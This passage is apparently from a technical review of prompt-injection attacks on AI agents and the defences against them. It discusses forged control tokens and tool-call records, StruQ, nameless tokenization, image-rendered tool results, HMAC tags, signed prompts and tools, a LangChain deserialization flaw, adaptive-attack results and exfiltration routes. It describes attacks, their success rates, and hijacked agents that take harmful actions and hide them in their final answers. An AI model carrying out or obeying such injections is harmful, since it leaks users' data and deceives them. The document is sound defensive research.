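Developers can train a model to give more weight to the source of an instruction. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tried to make models obey the system prompt more reliably. For training, they collected 1,850 realistic prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store and a similar service run by Hugging Face, and had a language model write user messages that either fitted each prompt's rules or conflicted with them. Fine-tuning on this material considerably improved performance on several benchmarks, but the researchers concluded that current techniques still do not make models follow system prompts reliably.

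Part of the difficulty is that models can break rules even when nobody is trying to make them do so. In a stress test without attacks, Mu and colleagues gave five commercial and open models a system prompt for an adventure game with between 1 and 20 simple rules. Every model's pass rate fell towards zero as the number of rules grew. Real prompts in their collection had about five rules on average. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. The study mostly concerned conflicts between the system prompt and the user, so it is only indirect evidence about tool results.

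In these experiments, the best case for training comes from models that represent instructions and data differently. *Nameless Tokenization* tested released models of this kind and found that the training protected them so well that removing forged control tokens added nothing. The training also lowered accuracy on ordinary tasks by 11.4 points. Such a model comes closer to meeting the second requirement of authentication because the distinction between instruction and data no longer rests on the text alone, although the software still has to label the two correctly.

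Training a model to respect its markers can also make forged markers more dangerous. *Same Bytes* compared three base models, which had only learned to predict text, with versions trained to follow instructions. In each pair, the instruction-trained model gave control tokens more weight relative to the same characters in ordinary text. This makes sense if the tokens appear in training only where a message really begins or ends. An attacker who can insert real control tokens can exploit what the model has learned about them.

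A model could instead learn to treat suspicious text with caution whatever its markers. Ye and colleagues object that this would defeat part of the purpose of roles. A model that distrusts anything resembling forged reasoning must also distrust its own reasoning, and a model wary of every request to upload a file will sometimes refuse its user. This objection is stronger if the model perceives roles poorly, because its extra suspicion will then fall on legitimate messages too. If training improves that perception, the model may not have to choose between safety and usefulness.

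### Forged records of the agent's own calls

An attacker may also forge a record of the agent's own actions, such as a tool call it never made. The model has no separate log to check and works from the text of the conversation each time it runs. If software inserts a call identical, token for token, to one the model might have made, the model receives the same input as if it had made the call. At best, it can notice that the call is unlike something it would write.

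There appears to be no published test in which researchers plant a forged record of a tool call, as an attacker would, and ask the model whether it made the call. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) is the closest work. It studies whether models notice edits to their earlier output, because many safety tests depend on such edits.

The researchers began with questions about simple preferences, such as indie games or blockbusters, and kept the ones that a model answered consistently across seven paraphrases. They then inserted text into the model's reasoning, its answer or an earlier turn, and asked the model afterwards whether all of its output was its own. Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9 and 35 percent of insertions that contradicted its preferences, depending on where they were. It never disowned text it had written. With stronger prompting,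 it detected 95 percent of the insertions in its reasoning.

Models sometimes resisted an insertion without identifying it as foreign. When the false text was a complete earlier turn, the case closest to a forged record, Opus 4.5 returned to its own preference in 28 percent of trials without reporting the insertion. In another 4 percent, it reported the insertion but went along with it. Asking a model whether a record is genuine is therefore a poor way to predict whether the record will influence it.

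Wang and colleagues also used longer transcripts, including software repair attempts full of tool calls. Opus 4.5 was good at distinguishing its own repair attempts from those of other companies' models, but close to chance on ordinary chats. GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. Claude Opus 4.6 classified almost all the repair attempts as not its own, including most of the successful ones it had made, which would make it useless as a detector. GPT-5.2 and the Gemini models were more likely to identify an attempt as their own if it had succeeded.

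Some of the apparent recognition came from hidden tags that the evaluation software had accidentally left in GPT-5.2's messages. Opus 4.5 cited these tags as a reason for thinking that the messages were not its own, and removing them changed the results substantially. A careful forger would leave fewer such clues. The transcripts were also whole histories under genuine assistant markers, while a record forged through an indirect injection would be a short passage inside a tool result, so the detection rates for such forgeries may be higher or lower.

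*When History Lies* (Wu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) inserted misleading but correctly formatted traces into the histories of airline and shopping assistants and measured how they affected the agent's next action. One trace showed a failed booking change in which the call used the wrong name for the payment argument. The failure had changed nothing, so the right next action was the same with or without the trace, but a model might still copy the wrong name.

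The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, got 32.1 percent of its previously correct decisions wrong after such an insertion. The researchers scored each model by averaging how often it made a required call correctly and how often it correctly made no call when none was needed. The insertions lowered this score from 67.1 to 47.2 percent for Qwen3-1.7B, but only from 71.7 to 65.9 percent for the larger Qwen3-32B.

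Wu and colleagues then trained the small model, which was given the misleading history, to match a teacher that received only a reliable summary of the situation. The small model's score on misleading histories rose to 87.0 percent. It also scored 84.5 percent on the original histories, so the gain in robustness did not reduce its ordinary performance. Standard fine-tuning on the correct answers raised the score to only 66.3 percent, largely because the model learned to avoid calling tools, and it completed just 34 percent of the required calls correctly.

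The trained model had learned to disregard misleading records, which it can do without knowing who wrote them. This ability could be more useful to an agent than recognising a forgery. However, the false records in the study imitated stale or mistaken history, and nobody adjusted them to defeat the training.

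## Can the software around the model authenticate messages and tool calls?

The harness has more information about a message's origin than the model does. It fetched the web page, ran the tool and loaded the system prompt itself, so it can label each piece of text correctly. But most models receive these labels in the same stream as text written by outsiders.

Telephone networks once had the same weakness, as Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) recount in *StruQ*. Early exchanges used a 2,600 Hz tone on the voice line to detect when a caller had hung up. Callers made free calls by producing that tone with a toy whistle from a cereal box, until engineers moved the signals to a separate channel. Agent developers have tried to get a similar separation by reserving markers that outside text can't produce, putting a secret in the markers, or signing the messages.

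### Markers that outside text cannot produce

StruQ puts the developer's instruction and the outside data in separate parts of the input, marked with new control tokens. A program deletes any text in the data that spells out those tokens. Chen and colleagues then trained two small open models, Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, to follow only the instruction part. Many training examples had an extra instruction in the data, sometimes behind made-up markers, and the correct answer ignored it.

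The StruQ paper tested its defense on 208 tasks against an attacker who knew the prompt and its format and wanted the model to print a particular word. Against an undefended Llama, forged messages with the exact markers succeeded 96 percent of the time, and those with unrelated markers succeeded 29 percent of the time. Nine near-copies of the real markers had success rates between 61 and 92 percent, so the attacker needed only a rough idea of the format. With StruQ, the exact markers never worked, and the near-copies worked at most 1 percent of the time. StruQ did not reduce the quality of Llama's ordinary answers.

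The control tokens may have provided little of this protection. When the researchers replaced some or all of them with ordinary text but kept the filter and the training, the best marker-based attack still succeeded only 1 percent of the time. Attacks without markers could also work. An automated search that reworded the injection to suit each task succeeded 9 percent of the time against the defended Llama and 36 percent against Mistral. Another search, which used the models' gradients, succeeded more than half the time against both.

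*Nameless Tokenization*, the 2026 survey of popular tokenizers, also proposes a way to reserve markers without retraining the model. Outsiders cannot forge a marker if the tokenizer never produces a control token from any text. Ordinary tokenizers don't meet this condition because they use the same function to convert both the template, which needs control tokens, and the messages, which should never contain them.

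The proposed software inserts the template's control tokens directly as numeric IDs. It passes everything else through a copy of the tokenizer that lacks the table linking written markers to control tokens. The model still responds to control tokens as before, but text can no longer produce them. A typed marker reaches the model as ordinary characters, with nothing deleted or changed.

This prevents attacks by construction, so nobody has to recognise them. *Nameless Tokenization* tried 16,415 altered versions of the markers. By default, 27.3 percent produced a control token. With the tokenizer option meant to prevent this, 5.1 percent still did, and with the new method none did. Ordinary prompts produced the same tokens as before, and accuracy on ordinary tasks was 88.9 percent, compared with 89.1 percent before.

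The effect on attacks was much less consistent. The table gives the success rates, in percent, of a forged user turn that told the model to reply with a set string. The "warning" is the earlier defensive sentence that tells the model to treat the user's message as data.

| Model | No warning: standard | No warning: nameless | Warning: standard | Warning: nameless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.7 | 99.0 | 8.1 | 2.4 |
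| Llama 3.1 8B | 100.0 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 50.0 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 100.0 | 67.2 | 99.0 | 23.3 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 100.0 | 98.0 | 45.9 | 41.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.3 | 100.0 |
| Average | 99.9 | 92.8 | 69.9 | 43.4 |

Nameless tokenization turns a forged marker into text that still resembles a real one. Attacks with misspelled markers, which never become control tokens, succeeded 93.0 percent of the time without the warning and 43.0 percent with it, almost the same as the averages for exact markers under nameless tokenization.

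The results also depended on the injected instruction. A second instruction, worded as a request for a verification code, succeeded 90.8 percent of the time with real control tokens and 92.0 percent without them, so the method gave no protection in that test. The test did not include the warning.

The findings on forged tool results are more encouraging for agents. With the warning in place, forged results succeeded against Qwen3.8 27B 53.4 percent of the time under the standard tokenizer and 0.7 percent of the time under the new method. Ministral, the only other model with a tool role, never followed a forged result under either tokenizer when given the warning.

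Removing the control tokens made forged system messages more successful, even on a model trained with a separate signal for instructions and data. On that model, nameless tokenization cut the success rate of forged user turns from 26.0 to 2.0 percent but raised that of forged system messages from 20.6 to 63.2 percent. *Nameless Tokenization* recommends the method as the default because it has no downside in ordinary use. That seems right for an operator who also tests how the model treats look-alikes.

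It also protects only prompts that pass through the new software. If a service accepts token numbers directly from callers, or another program rebuilds the prompt later, the guarantee no longer holds. For a closed model, only the provider can install the software.

### Why deleting known markers is not enough

A simpler defence searches outside text for the model's markers and removes them. *Nameless Tokenization* compared its method with three filters, which deleted the markers, replaced them with a placeholder or swapped their characters for similar-looking ones. Without the warning, deletion cut the success rate of forged user turns from 99.9 to 74.6 percent. It cut the rate further than nameless tokenization did because it removed the marker's visible text as well as the control token. With the warning, the two methods were about equal, at 42.5 and 43.4 percent.

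However, a filter can remove only what is on its list. Developers have to update the list for every new model and include the markers for tool calls and reasoning, which they often overlook. Text that merely resembles a marker still gets through. Attacks with misspelled markers succeeded 93.0 percent of the time under each of the three filters, the same rate as with no filter. Chen and colleagues had to add a near-copy of a marker to StruQ's list after finding that it worked as an attack.

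Filtering can also inadvertently help the attacker. Ministral 3 8B never obeyed a forged tool result that arrived intact, but it obeyed 76.7 percent of them after a filter had replaced the markers with placeholders. The researchers don't explain this, and it may be specific to that model. Still, developers can't assume that a partly cleaned message is safer than the original.

Filters also damage legitimate text. An agent that reads bug reports about chat templates, or logs of other agents, needs to see the markers. On 200 questions about passages that contained them, models averaged 59.9 percent with nameless tokenization, 2.2 percent with a filter that deleted the markers, and about 24 percent with the other two filters. The standard tokenizer also did badly, at 8.5 percent. The passages were synthetic, so these results don't show how often real agents meet this problem.

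### Sending outside text as an image

*Render Before Reading*, whose attacks on ten models were described earlier, tests a defence called Pictionary that keeps tool results out of the text tokenizer. The harness turns every tool result into a picture of black text on a white background, so nothing in it can become a text control token. The system prompt, the user's request and the tool schemas remain text. The model can still read the picture, but it is less likely to follow instructions in it.

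Zhang and colleagues first measured this inclination without any attack. They gave six models two harmless, conflicting instructions, such as to reply with different words, with one in text and the other in an image. The models followed the text instruction 2 to 300 times as often as the image instruction. When the only instruction was in an image, they nearly always followed it, so they could read it.

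The harness treats all tool results as untrusted and moves them to a channel with less authority, without checking who wrote them. To see what a well-informed attacker could do, the researchers replayed their whole pool of automated and human attacks, including some designed for images. The table gives the percentage of AgentDojo's banking cases in which at least one attack worked.

| Model | Results sent as text | Results sent as images |
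|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3 | 11.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0 | 16.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6 | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.3 | 31.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 77.8 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0 | 97.8 |

The defence greatly helped three models that were otherwise easy to attack, but barely helped a fourth. The percentages for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 are consistent with a set of 42 cases, which would mean that each model improved by a single case. This is little evidence that rendering helps the models that already resist best.

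It also has drawbacks. On a customer-service benchmark, three models' completion rates were only 0.9 to 2.1 percentage points lower than with text. On a software-repair benchmark, GPT-5.4 mini lost 10 points and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 9, though Kimi-K2.6 lost none. An edit to source code has to match the original exactly, so one misread character can ruin it. Images also cost more to process, although the total cost never more than doubled.

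The defence depends on developers training models mostly to follow instructions given as text, as they do now. When Zhang and colleagues trained three models on harmless instructions shown as images, the success rate of injections in images rose by 13 to 19 percentage points. Developers who train agents to work from screenshots may weaken the defence in the same way. It also doesn't help when the attacker's content is already an image, such as a scanned document.

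### Secret markers that change with each request

If the harness creates its markers only when a request arrives, an attacker can't copy them in advance. *FATH* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a harness that creates five new tags for every query with HMAC, a standard method for deriving a short code from a message and a secret key. The tags in its examples have eight hexadecimal characters, which allows about 4.3 billion possibilities (16⁸), so even an attacker who knows the whole design has almost no chance of guessing one.

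One tag encloses the user's instruction and another encloses the outside text. The prompt tells the model to answer the user inside a third tag, for authorised responses, and to use two more tags for its reasoning and for any response to other instructions. Ordinary code then keeps only the text inside the authorised tag from the output. The model may respond to an injected instruction, as long as it puts the response in the section that the code discards.

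The code can verify the tag, but the model alone determines the text inside it. If the model treats an injected instruction as the user's and answers it in the authorised section, the code accepts the answer. Wang and colleagues tested this with an attacker who knew the design but not the current tags. The attack never succeeded against GPT-3.5, but it succeeded against Llama 3 8B 26 to 34 percent of the time, depending on the injected task. Attackers who didn't know the design had succeeded against Llama at most 10 percent of the time. The tags were equally secret for both models, so the difference probably reflects how reliably each model followed the rules for using them.

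Another experiment supports this. The informed attack on GPT-3.5 succeeded 6 to 18 percent of the time when the researchers removed the secret tags, and 34 to 56 percent when they kept the tags but removed the rules about where to put each response. The rules therefore contributed more to the defense than the tags, which still helped somewhat.

On InjecAgent's 510 direct-harm cases, neither model carried out any attacks, even those from the informed attacker. That is a strong result for agents, though both models are old and the researchers had to write a different prompt for this benchmark. The defence lowered the quality of ordinary answers, as rated by another model, from 7.9 to 6.9 out of 10 for GPT-3.5 and from 8.3 to 6.7 for Llama.

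A model can use a tag only if the tag is in its input, and it could repeat the tag in its output. Replacing the tags for each query limits the damage, because a leaked tag won't work for later queries. The developer can publish everything else about the design.

### What a signature proves

A digital signature lets software check a message's origin without sharing a secret with the sender. The sender signs with a private key, and anyone can check the result with the matching public key. Peh (2025), in *Prompt Fencing*, applies this to each piece of a prompt:

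σ = Sign(SK, H(C ‖ M))

Here C is the content and M is a set of labels for its type, source, time and level of trust. The symbol ‖ joins the two, H reduces them to a short fingerprint, and SK is the private key. The receiving program recomputes the fingerprint from the message it received and uses the public key to check it against the signature σ. The check fails if even one character of the content or the labels has changed.

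Suppose an agent requests reviews of a gardening book from a library's catalogue. The catalogue returns a review, "Clear advice, four stars", with labels that identify the library and the request, and signs the review and labels together. The harness can then check the signature to confirm that the library sent this review and that nobody has altered it since. The check will fail if someone changes "four" to "one" on the way, or if a stranger without the library's key sends a different review in its name.

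Now suppose the reviewer added a sentence telling any agent that reads the review to reserve the reviewer's own book as well. The library publishes reviews unedited, so it signs this one like any other. The check passes, as it should, because the library did send this text, but the signature isn't evidence of what the reviewer intended.

The harness then gives the review to the model, which reads the words but can't perform the calculation. The model might treat the extra sentence as part of the review or as an instruction. The harness can label the text as untrusted, but it can't make the model respect the label.

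Most injections in this field work like the second review. The dentist's reviews in InjecAgent and the calendar invitations that Nassi and colleagues sent to Gemini both came through genuine tools. The tools passed on exactly what someone had written, so signatures on their results would have been valid.

### Prompt Fencing and A2AS

In Peh's system, a gateway verifies every signature before the prompt reaches the model and rejects the whole prompt if any check fails. The system prompt explains the labels and tells the model never to follow instructions in untrusted sections. Peh tested the system on restaurant reviews with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Injections that demanded an impossible rating succeeded in 260 of 300 attempts on unprotected prompts and in none of 300 with the labels and instructions.

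The signatures can't have caused that fall. None of the 300 attempts forged a label, so the gateway had nothing to reject, and the models could not verify anything themselves. The improvement must have come from the labels and the instructions about them, which an unsigned version would also have had. Peh did not test an unsigned version or an attacker who adapted the injections to the new instructions.

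One test targeted the signatures, using a review that contained a forged label marking text as trusted. The gateway rejected it because the signature was invalid. One case is enough to show that the program works, since the difficulty of forging the signature comes from well-studied mathematics. Signing and verifying together take only 2.24 milliseconds per request. Peh acknowledges that "fencing addresses authentication but not interpretation."

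*A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) proposes a broader framework with a similar structure. It wraps user messages and tool results in tags that state their source and carry a short integrity hash, a fingerprint of the content and its origin. The harness can reject a message whose hash is wrong, and instructions in the prompt tell the model to distrust what the tags enclose. Each agent also has a "behaviour certificate" listing the tools and files it may use, and ordinary code enforces these limits.

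The proposal, which has contributors from Google, Meta, Amazon's cloud division and other large companies, compares its role to that of HTTPS on the web, but this is premature because the paper reports no measurements. It also doesn't say whether the hashes depend on a secret key. Without one, anyone who knows the method can calculate the right hash for their own message, so the hash would reveal accidental damage but not a careful forgery. Neelou and colleagues concede that models may interpret the instructions differently and that small models may not follow them reliably.

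### Signed tool definitions

Signatures are more useful for tool descriptions, which models are meant to trust. Under MCP, a server can change a tool's description after the user has approved it. *ETDI* (2025) proposes that the provider sign the whole definition, including the name, description, input and output schemas, version number and permissions. The agent's client checks the signature when it discovers a tool and flags the tool if the signature is missing or invalid.

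Under ETDI, any functional change to a tool requires a new version, a new signature and fresh approval from the user. Without this rule, a harmless tool could turn malicious after approval, which security researchers call a "rug pull". *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of MCP security, describes how a registry would support the rule by storing the public keys, the signed definitions and a log of changes. The registry would also make it harder for an impostor to offer a tool under a well-known provider's name.

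An attacker who knows the scheme can still publish a tool under their own name and put hostile instructions in its description from the first version. The signature would correctly identify the attacker as the provider, so whoever approves the tool has to notice the instructions. The signature also covers only the definition, so the results the tool later returns may contain anything.

### A genuine call from a hijacked model

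All these checks apply to the model's input. A harness can also check that a tool call came from the model, that the tool exists, and that the arguments fit the schema. But if an injection gets the model to email the attacker, the call will have correct syntax and a valid identifier, and it will pass all three checks. OpenAI's strict mode, which forces calls to fit their schemas, would make such a call more likely to pass.

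The harness must therefore decide separately whether this agent should take this action now. This decision, called authorisation, requires permission checks that do not depend on why the model made the call. Authentication still matters because approving an action does little good if the harness then runs a different one.

Harnesses often alter tool calls, even without an attacker. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) compared the calls that models wrote with the commands that computers ran, and found that all 10 harnesses and 10 of 22 MCP servers in the study altered some calls. In a collection of 47,828 shell calls, 426 failed because Bash or Python could not parse the command. In 306 of those failures (72 percent), the software had damaged a valid command but reported the error to the agent as a mistake in the agent's own text.

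Those failures were visible, but when the software altered the backslashes in a Bash command, the computer ran the wrong action without reporting an error 80.7 percent of the time. A user who had approved the original command would have had no sign that a different one had run.

An attacker can exploit the same weakness if the program that approves a call interprets it differently from the program that runs it. The approval then applies to a call that never runs, and the log records that call instead of the one that did. *Oops!... I Parsed It Again* (2026) reports that such mismatches are common and that even two of the official software kits for MCP accept different inputs.

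The remedy is to interpret each call once, keep only the fields that the approved schema allows, and pass the same result to both the approval check and the tool. If the call crosses a network, the harness seals it together with its identifier so that the receiver can detect changes. The log should record the call that actually ran. In the study's tests, this design withstood every attack and all 7,412 specially made inputs. Authentication works well here because the program at each end can reject a message that fails its check.

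### When the harness mistakes data for its own structure

Harnesses also use internal markers, which outsiders can sometimes imitate. LangChain, a popular framework for building agents, had a flaw of this kind until December 2025. The framework converts objects in a program's memory into text so that it can store them and rebuild them later, and it marks the text that represents its own objects with a reserved key.

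The functions that wrote this text did not check whether a user's data already contained the same key. If it did, LangChain would rebuild the data as a legitimate LangChain object instead of treating it as plain user data, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025). The same error occurs when a tokenizer turns a typed marker into a control token. In LangChain's case, however, the model's judgement played no part, so even a model that resisted every injection would not have prevented the software from misreading stored data.

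NIST's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, rates the flaw as exploitable over a network without an account or user action, with a high impact on confidentiality. Cyata, the security company that found the flaw, stressed that it was in the framework's core, not an optional add-on. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that an attacker could have obtained the secrets in a program's environment, such as cloud credentials and keys for language-model services.

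Cyata researcher Yarden Porat told SiliconANGLE that agent frameworks often store a model's structured output and rebuild it later, which lets a single prompt reach a surprising amount of code. An advisory in GitLab's database describes a similar flaw in LangChain's JavaScript version, where prompt injection can control some of the model output fields that reach the vulnerable code. An attacker might therefore only need to influence what the model writes, without direct access to the application.

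LangChain fixed the Python version in releases 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 by escaping the reserved key, which marks it as ordinary data wherever it appears in a user's text. A later advisory in GitLab's database describes another gap in this protection, since fixed, that could let some hostile data avoid the escaping. According to the advisory, applications were unlikely to be exposed if they accepted only a fixed form of input, such as a plain string, before passing anything to LangChain.

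## Which protections hold when the attacker knows the whole interface?

Authentication can establish where a message came from, but it can't stop a hijacked model from misusing its tools, because the model's calls are genuine. Even when an attacker knows every prompt, schema and template, training the model to resist injections makes attacks succeed less often, and restrictions in the surrounding software limit the damage when they do succeed.

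### Testing against an attacker who adapts

An attack written before a defence existed is a poor test of that defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get forbidden output), using attacks tuned to each defence. In the original evaluations, attacks on most of the defences had success rates near zero. The tuned attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences.

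Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows how the defence works and has plenty of computing power. Few real attackers would use that much on one target, so the 90 percent figure doesn't predict how often attacks will succeed in practice. But a defence tested only against old attacks may have done well because the attackers didn't know how it worked, and a leak could remove that advantage.

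The choice of attack can matter as much as the defence. In *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) put specially trained control tokens at the start of the input to four small models. The tokens cut the success rate of hand-written injections to 0.24 percent on the largest benchmark tested, but an automated search that used the models' gradients still succeeded 48.8 percent of the time on another benchmark.

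### A competition with the conversation in view

Participants in the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed in March 2026 could see much of what a leak would reveal, though not the full tool definitions. They saw the conversation, the target call and the tools the agent had already used. An outsider would normally have to discover such details separately, for example the identifier of a particular email.

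Of the roughly 271,000 attempts, 3.2 percent succeeded, but the rate ranged from 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants had the same kind of information whichever model they attacked, and the organisers hid the models' names, so the 17-fold difference probably reflects the models themselves. A well-trained model can resist most attacks even when the attacker knows a great deal about the task.

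These rates understate how often the agents did something harmful, because most scenarios counted an attack as successful only if the agent's final answer also hid it. An agent that leaks private data has done the damage even if it then tells the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 percent of attempts, and about 53 percent of those also passed the check on the final answer. For Claude Opus 4.5, about 24 percent of harmful actions passed that check, which implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2 percent of attempts.

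A low success rate per attempt also gives limited protection against someone who keeps trying. For every model, the number of successful attacks grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. In the final results, at least one attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. No attack succeeded against Opus in the other 24 scenarios, although it faced about 12,000 attempts across all 37, or around 320 per scenario on average.

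Attackers can also reuse an attack that worked on one model against others. Dziemian and colleagues took 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 and reran them on the other models, where they succeeded 44 to 81 percent of the time, depending on the model. Attacks that had beaten only weaker models rarely worked on stronger ones.

The competition can't show how much the disclosed information helped, because every participant had it. Measuring that would require a second, randomly chosen group to attack the same scenarios without seeing the conversation or the target call. The small effect of correct names in earlier experiments suggests that this group might have done almost as well, but it might also have failed nearly every time.

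Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on the models' vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because participants knew more than most real attackers would. The organisers also asked vendors to switch off the filters that normally protect some of the models. But an attacker with the full tool definitions, more time or more skill could do better than the average participant, so "upper bound" is too strong if the whole interface has leaked.

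### Figures from late 2026

Newer models often resist the standard attacks almost completely. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which the AI company Reflection published in November with its first open-weight model, compares 11 models in Reflection's own harness. Reflection used adapted versions of two injection benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn, with 949 and 560 attacked cases per model. Each case hid the same fixed AgentDojo message, written as if it came from the user, in a tool result.

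Reflection then repeated the tests with a short policy in the developer prompt. Under the policy, the agent must treat tool results as data and ignore any instructions in them. The table shows attack success rates in percent for six of the models.

| Model | AgentDojo version: no policy | With policy | AgentDyn version: no policy | With policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
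| Kimi K3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Beam | 3.1 | 0.3 | 3.6 | 0.0 |
| Muse Glimmer | 3.0 | 0.0 | 17.0 | 0.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5 | 5.2 | 38.6 | 11.6 |
| Inkling 1T | 43.4 | 1.1 | 45.4 | 4.6 |

The policy had little effect on completion rates when there was no attack. The models' rates changed by −5.2 to +2.0 points on the first benchmark and by −5.0 to +6.6 on the second, where one task is worth 1.7 points. Reflection publishes the whole policy, so the policy can't rely on secrecy, but the attack message was not written to get around it. Reflection warns that the results do not measure robustness to attackers who adapt.

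A separate test did use such an attacker. Reflection commissioned Gray Swan, which ran the public competition, to test Beam with an automated system that could make up to 200 attempts on each scenario. Individual attempts rarely worked, but in a group of tests that included indirect injection, a persistent search could still find a way through in most scenarios. Both can be true because even a 1 percent chance of success per attempt gives an 87 percent chance of at least one success in 200 independent attempts.

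Gray Swan ran its injection tests in other harnesses, so the results don't show how well Reflection's written policy would protect against the same attacker. Gray Swan also replayed recorded tasks with an attacker trained against Claude models, which makes comparisons between models uncertain.

### Coding agents before and after a redesign

Xie and colleagues extracted the prompts of six coding agents and used the prompts to tailor an attack to each agent. They connected a tool they controlled, asked the agent for something harmless, and counted how often it ran their chosen command in its terminal. They made ten attempts for each agent-model pair.

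On the older releases, the attack worked at least twice in ten attempts on all 25 pairs, and its average success rate was 73 percent. Xie and colleagues then tested newer releases of five of the agents, four of them with the same two Claude models as before. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Agent | Model first sees only tool names in newer release | Claude Sonnet 4: older | Newer | Claude Sonnet 4.5: older | Newer |
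|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Yes | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Claude Code | Yes | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Cline | No | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Windsurf | No | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

The newer versions of Cursor and Claude Code at first show the model only the names of the available tools and load a full description when the model needs it. The attack relied on instructions in the malicious tool's description to get the agent to call that tool, so without the description the agent usually had no reason to call it. The models were the same, so better training can't explain the fall in the attack's success rate.

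Ten attempts give only a rough estimate. One success in ten is consistent with a true rate from 0.3 to 45 percent, and no successes in ten with a rate of up to 31 percent. Still, chance would almost never produce a fall from ten successes to one. All the attempts used the same user request, so the results may not apply to the agents' other tasks.

The releases also differed in other ways. Cursor went from version 1.7 to 3.3, and its developers could have changed its prompt, filters or confirmation rules in between. Xie and colleagues did not test the new Cursor with full descriptions switched back on, which would have isolated the redesign's effect. The redesign is the most likely explanation because both agents that adopted it improved sharply and neither of the others did. However, the attack still relied on the tool's description, so the retest does not show how well the redesign would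 protect against an attacker who had adapted to it.

Xie and colleagues call the redesign the decisive layer of defence and write that agents without it remain exposed whichever model they use. Their results contradict the second claim, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 never ran the command on any agent, including Cline and Windsurf. Gemini 3.1 Pro ran it in every attempt on Cline, Windsurf and Trae but in only three of ten on Cursor. The redesign therefore seems to matter most when the model is easy to hijack.

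### Withholding a description from the model

The redesign hides the description from the model, and hostile text can't influence a model that never reads it. This protection doesn't depend on secrecy from the attacker, who wrote the description in this attack. It would work just as well if Cursor's developers published their prompt, their code and the rule for loading descriptions.

Hiding the agent's own tool descriptions from outsiders keeps information from the attacker until someone extracts or leaks it, but hostile text still reaches the model. An agent can hide its descriptions without limiting when it loads them, or the reverse. For example, an open-source agent could publish all its schemas and still load them only when needed.

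The redesign still leaves gaps. The model reads each tool's name, which an attacker can choose to make the model more likely to pick the tool, and it reads the full description of any tool it loads. Instructions in an email or web page also still reach the model if the agent reads that content with a legitimate tool.

Xie and colleagues did not measure whether the redesign made the agents less useful. A model given only tool names might overlook a suitable tool or load the wrong one, and fetching each description takes an extra step. But leaving out unneeded descriptions shortens the input. Developers would have to run the same tasks with both designs to find out which effect is larger.

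### Permission checks and command allowlists

For a coding agent, the simplest permission check is an allowlist, a set of commands that the agent may run without asking. The harness blocks any other command or asks the user to approve it. An attacker who has read the allowlist knows which actions remain possible but can't add to them.

Xie and colleagues found such checks in several of the agents they tested. Claude Code had the most detailed check, which examined the separate parts of a compound command, while Cline's default settings had neither an allowlist nor a confirmation step for risky actions. But the check has to be sound, and after Claude Code's source leaked, researchers found a flaw in its check.

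A rule in the system prompt is much weaker than one in code. The system prompts of Cline and Trae restricted running commands from outside sources, but Cursor's did not. With GPT-5, the attack on the older releases succeeded in 20 percent of attempts on Cline and Trae and 90 percent on Cursor, a gap Xie and colleagues attribute to the rule. But with Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, Cline ran the attacker's command every time despite the rule.

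An allowlist can't stop an attacker from misusing a permitted action. In one of the competition's scenarios, an agent looked for urgent emails, and the attacker wanted it to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. An email assistant needs permission to mark messages as read, so a check on the type of action would let this through. Checking arguments can help in some cases, such as by limiting payments to accounts the user has already approved, but no simple rule identifies an important email.

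These protections limit what the agent can do by itself. A strict allowlist interrupts the work whenever a task needs an unusual command, and a loose one permits more attacks. Asking the user each time avoids blocking legitimate work but slows it down. It also relies on the user to notice the one dangerous request among many routine ones, which becomes less likely as requests increase.

### Keeping private data away from outside communication

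A check on individual actions may miss harm that arises only when they are combined. Willison identifies three abilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private information, exposure to content that an attacker can write, and a way to send information out. An agent with all three can read a hostile instruction, collect the data and send it to the attacker. If the agent lacks any one of these abilities, this kind of theft fails even when the attacker knows every tool and the model follows the instruction.

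Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers demonstrated such thefts between 2023 and 2025. He writes that vendors promptly fixed almost all of the vulnerabilities, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. This fix doesn't require the model to recognise an injection.

This protection requires the developer to find every route by which an agent could send out stolen information. Email is an obvious one, but an agent can also put the information in the web address of an image it loads or a link it gives the user to click. On its own, GitHub's official MCP server could read public bug reports that anyone may file, open private code, and publish changes where outsiders could see them.

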